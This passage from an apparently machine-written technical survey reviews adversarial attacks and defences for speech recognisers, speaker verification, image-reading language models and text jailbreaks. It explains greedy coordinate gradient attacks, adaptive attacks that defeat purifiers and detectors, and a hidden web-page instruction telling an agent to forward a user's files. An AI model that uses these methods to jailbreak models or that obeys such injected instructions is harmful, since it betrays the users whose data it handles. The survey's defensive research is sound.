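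Against an attacker who did not know about the vocoder, the word error rate against the true text was 37.2%, and the transcription had nothing in common with the attacker's phrase. When the attacker computed gradients through the vocoder, the error against the true text rose to 97.6%, while the error against the target was still 93.0%. Żelasko and colleagues present the vocoder as a useful countermeasure because the attacker's phrase did not appear. But the user got a useless transcription, which would not be counted in a test that measures only targeted successes. The attack also ran for at most 125 steps, so a longer one might have produced the attacker's phrase.

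Diffusion-based purification has also been applied to speech. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) reports that two noise steps cut attack success to 0%, and that more steps make clean speech harder to recognise. As with DiffPure on images, the 0% measures robustness to a white-box attacker only if the attack was optimised through the purifier.

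### Transformations as detectors

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) uses transformations to detect attacks. It transcribes both the original recording $x$ and a transformed version $g(x)$, and flags an attack if the two texts differ too much. The method assumes that small changes to the audio will alter a transcription forced by an attacker but not the transcription of clean speech. All five transformations tested worked well against attackers who did not know about them.

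An informed attacker has to force the phrase twice. If $\ell$ is the loss for the target phrase, the attack minimises

$$c\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\ell(x+\delta,\tau)+\ell(g(x+\delta),\tau).$$

Hussain and colleagues ran this attack for 5,000 steps and reduced the permitted change by a fifth after each success. Treating the transformation as the identity in the backward pass was enough to break quantisation and filtering. This failed against Mel inversion and linear predictive coding (LPC), so they wrote differentiable versions of both. Mel inversion rebuilds the sound from a Mel spectrogram. LPC describes each short stretch of sound by a filter, then feeds artificial noise through that filter to recreate it.

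| Transformation | Largest change (16-bit steps) | Exact phrase, original | Exact phrase, transformed | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 92 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 342 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| LPC | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
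| Mel inversion | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |

The detector score is the chance that the system rates a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Filtering gave almost no protection. LPC and Mel inversion also failed, but only against changes more than 25 times as large as those that worked without a defence. At 500 steps the noise is slightly louder than the background in a quiet room, and at 2,000 it is obvious.

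This is a better result than most input transformations achieve on images, partly because the attacker has to satisfy two conditions at once and partly because these two transformations discard much of the waveform. But a detector can only reject a recording, so someone who wants to stop a voice assistant from working can do so by triggering the detector. Researchers building audio CAPTCHAs later bypassed WaveGuard 99% of the time with a different kind of attack, using speech that people can follow but recognisers cannot transcribe.

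### Speaker recognition

A speaker recogniser identifies who is talking, so it outputs a single label, as an image classifier does. An impostor who wants access to a particular person's account would naturally use a targeted attack. For this reason, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses only targeted attacks, including some by attackers who know the purifier's weights.

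The largest comparison, *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), used untargeted attacks to test 22 transformations, most of which failed once the attacker adapted to them. BPDA with the identity did not break compression at a fixed bit rate, such as Speex. Chen and colleagues found that this compression shifts the signal in time, which makes the identity a poor approximation, and suggested that a better approximation might succeed.

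The one transformation that stood out, called feature compression, works on the features that the recogniser extracts from the sound:

1. The recogniser turns the recording into $N$ frames, each a list of numbers.
2. A clustering method, starting from randomly chosen frames, sorts them into $K$ groups of similar frames, where $K$ is smaller than $N$.
3. The average of each group replaces its members, which leaves $K$ frames.

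Chen and colleagues built several transformations into a recogniser for 251 speakers and trained each version adversarially with the transformation in place. The perturbation budget was 0.002, or about 66 units on the 16-bit scale. The attack used 100 PGD steps and, for random transformations, averaged over 50 draws.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.06% | 0% |
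| Adversarial training alone | 95.67% | 53.83% |
| With downsampling | 95.32% | 44.06% |
| With median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% |
| With added noise | 95.57% | 59.22% |
| With quantisation | 95.74% | 64.08% |
| With feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% |

Two of the five combinations in the table were less robust than adversarial training alone, as often happens with images. Feature compression appeared to add almost 32 points to robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues then strengthened the attack on a sample of 1,000 recordings by increasing the number of draws until accuracy stopped falling and choosing the best step size for each model. Robust accuracy fell to 60.62% with feature compression and 47.0% without it, which reduced the gain to 13.62 points. The attacker also needed 27,500 gradients for each recording instead of 100.

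They credit the gain to randomness during training. The clustering starts from different frames each time, so the model trains on many versions of every recording, much as it would with a larger training set. This explanation fits both the higher clean accuracy and the large gains that extra images bring to adversarial training.

No later attack on this combination seems to have appeared. *QFA2SR* (2023), which attacks speaker recognisers by transferring samples from other models, tested seven of the simpler transformations but not feature compression. These transformations either failed to stop the attack or made the recogniser much worse on ordinary voices. The 13.62 points therefore still stand, but they have not been tested very hard, because Chen and colleagues tuned only ordinary PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The obvious next test is the attack that Sitawarin's group used against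 random transformations of images.

### Models that read images

A multimodal language model such as LLaVA answers questions about pictures. An image encoder, usually CLIP, turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a small connecting layer passes these to a language model. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through all three parts and adjust the pixels until the model writes a chosen sentence.

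Schlarmann and colleagues proposed a defence called FARE in 2024, which retrains only the encoder. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, it minimises

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The new encoder learns to give an attacked image the same vectors that the old one gave the clean image. This requires no labels, and the language model can stay as it is because it still receives the same kind of vectors as before.

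In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tried to force LLaVA to write chosen captions. They ran 10,000 attack steps on each of 25 photographs, with three target captions per photograph. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The FARE encoder partly blocked the attack at a budget of 4/255, but at 8/255 the attack mostly succeeded. An encoder from the AdvXL project, adversarially trained from the start on a very large collection of web images and captions, largely stopped the attack at both budgets.

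The encoders rank in the same order under untargeted attacks at 8/255. The caption score measures similarity to human-written captions, and the answer columns show accuracy on questions about images.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
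| Adversarial training on web data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Web data, then whole-model training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE does worse because it has to stay close to CLIP's original vectors. But FARE was also trained on far less data, so the table cannot confirm this explanation. The ImageNet-only encoder in the third row did not have this constraint and was less robust than FARE, although it is also a smaller network. The amount and kind of training data may therefore matter more than the constraint.

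The last row shows the result of running PGD through the whole system during training but updating only the connecting layer and the language model. Doing the same with an ordinary CLIP encoder reduced the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under attack stayed close to zero. An attacker can make ordinary CLIP output almost anything, so the later layers probably had no reliable signal to learn from. Retraining the robust encoder during this stage reduced the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

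### Adding noise to the image

Malik and colleagues also tried input randomisation, adding random noise to the image before an ordinary CLIP encoder processes it. They attacked the system with EOT, sampling noise from the same range the defence used. The noise still raised performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, and it lowered performance on clean images only slightly.

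They trace the improvement to the encoder's output. Adding noise raised the cosine similarity between the vectors for attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The attack's perturbation was apparently fragile, and the noise partly undid it. For the adversarially trained model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise, so there was little left for noise to correct.

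However, Malik and colleagues say the benefit does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and recommend noise only as a practical defence against weaker ones. An attacker who knows the noise distribution is white-box in the usual sense, so the EOT attack's search was probably not thorough enough.

### Why text is different

An image gives the attacker continuous numbers to adjust, but text does not. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. Suppose an attacker adds a string $s$ of $m$ tokens to a request $q$, hoping to make the model comply with something it should refuse. If $y$ is the refusal, the min-max objective becomes

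$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(q,y)}\Big[\max_{s\in V^m}L(\theta,\,q\,s,\,y)\Big].$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings, and a small gradient step from one string does not lead to another.

The gradient can still suggest which tokens to change. The model represents each token by a vector, called an embedding. Replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at position $i$ changes the loss by roughly

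$$(e_v-e_u)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i}L,$$

where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the two embeddings. A swap is a large jump, so this estimate is often wrong. Greedy coordinate gradient, a widely used white-box attack, uses it only to make a shortlist. It then tries hundreds of swaps on the real model and keeps the best one. A targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen reply, such as one that begins by agreeing to the request. Each step takes hundreds of forward passes, compared with one forward and one backward pass for PGD on an image, so running the full attack before every training update is rarely practical.

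### Training language models on attacks

One way to save computation is to keep a pool of attack prompts and improve only a few of them at each update. Another is to collect prompts once and train on them repeatedly, usually mixed with ordinary requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. But a fixed collection approximates the inner maximum poorly, because the attacks stay the same as the model changes. Adding more similar attacks does not solve this. In tests reported in November 2026, AI agents retrained on a larger but more repetitive set of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four cases.

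The alternative is to attack the model's internal states, which are continuous. Training then perturbs the embeddings $e(q)$, or the activations of a later layer, and PGD works as it does for images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(q,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,e(q)+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

This is much faster, but the budget no longer describes what an attacker can do. Most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text, so the model is trained to resist attacks that nobody could type. Swapping one token for another falls outside the budget if their embeddings are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Robustness to real prompts then depends on how well the training generalises, and measuring that requires attacks with real prompts. In 2026, attacks designed by AI agents defeated an adversarially trained language model.

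### Paraphrasing and random edits

Paraphrasing is the closest equivalent to an input transformation. A second model rewrites the prompt before the main model reads it, which usually destroys the string of odd tokens that a gradient attack produces. A white-box attacker can include the paraphraser in the search and look for strings that it copies or rewrites into something equally harmful.

Random edits correspond to input randomisation. The system makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. Suppose an attack string has 100 characters and the system changes each with probability 10%. If the attack fails once five characters have changed, it works in only 2.4% of copies, and the vote almost always blocks it. If the attacker uses EOT to find a string that still works after 15 changes, it works in 96% of copies. Random edits therefore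 protect the model because the original attack is fragile, as random resizing did.

Some attacks on language models do not depend on exact wording or spelling. For example, a web page can hide an ordinary English sentence that tells an agent to forward the user's files. A good paraphrase keeps the sentence's meaning, and the agent can still understand it with a few wrong letters.
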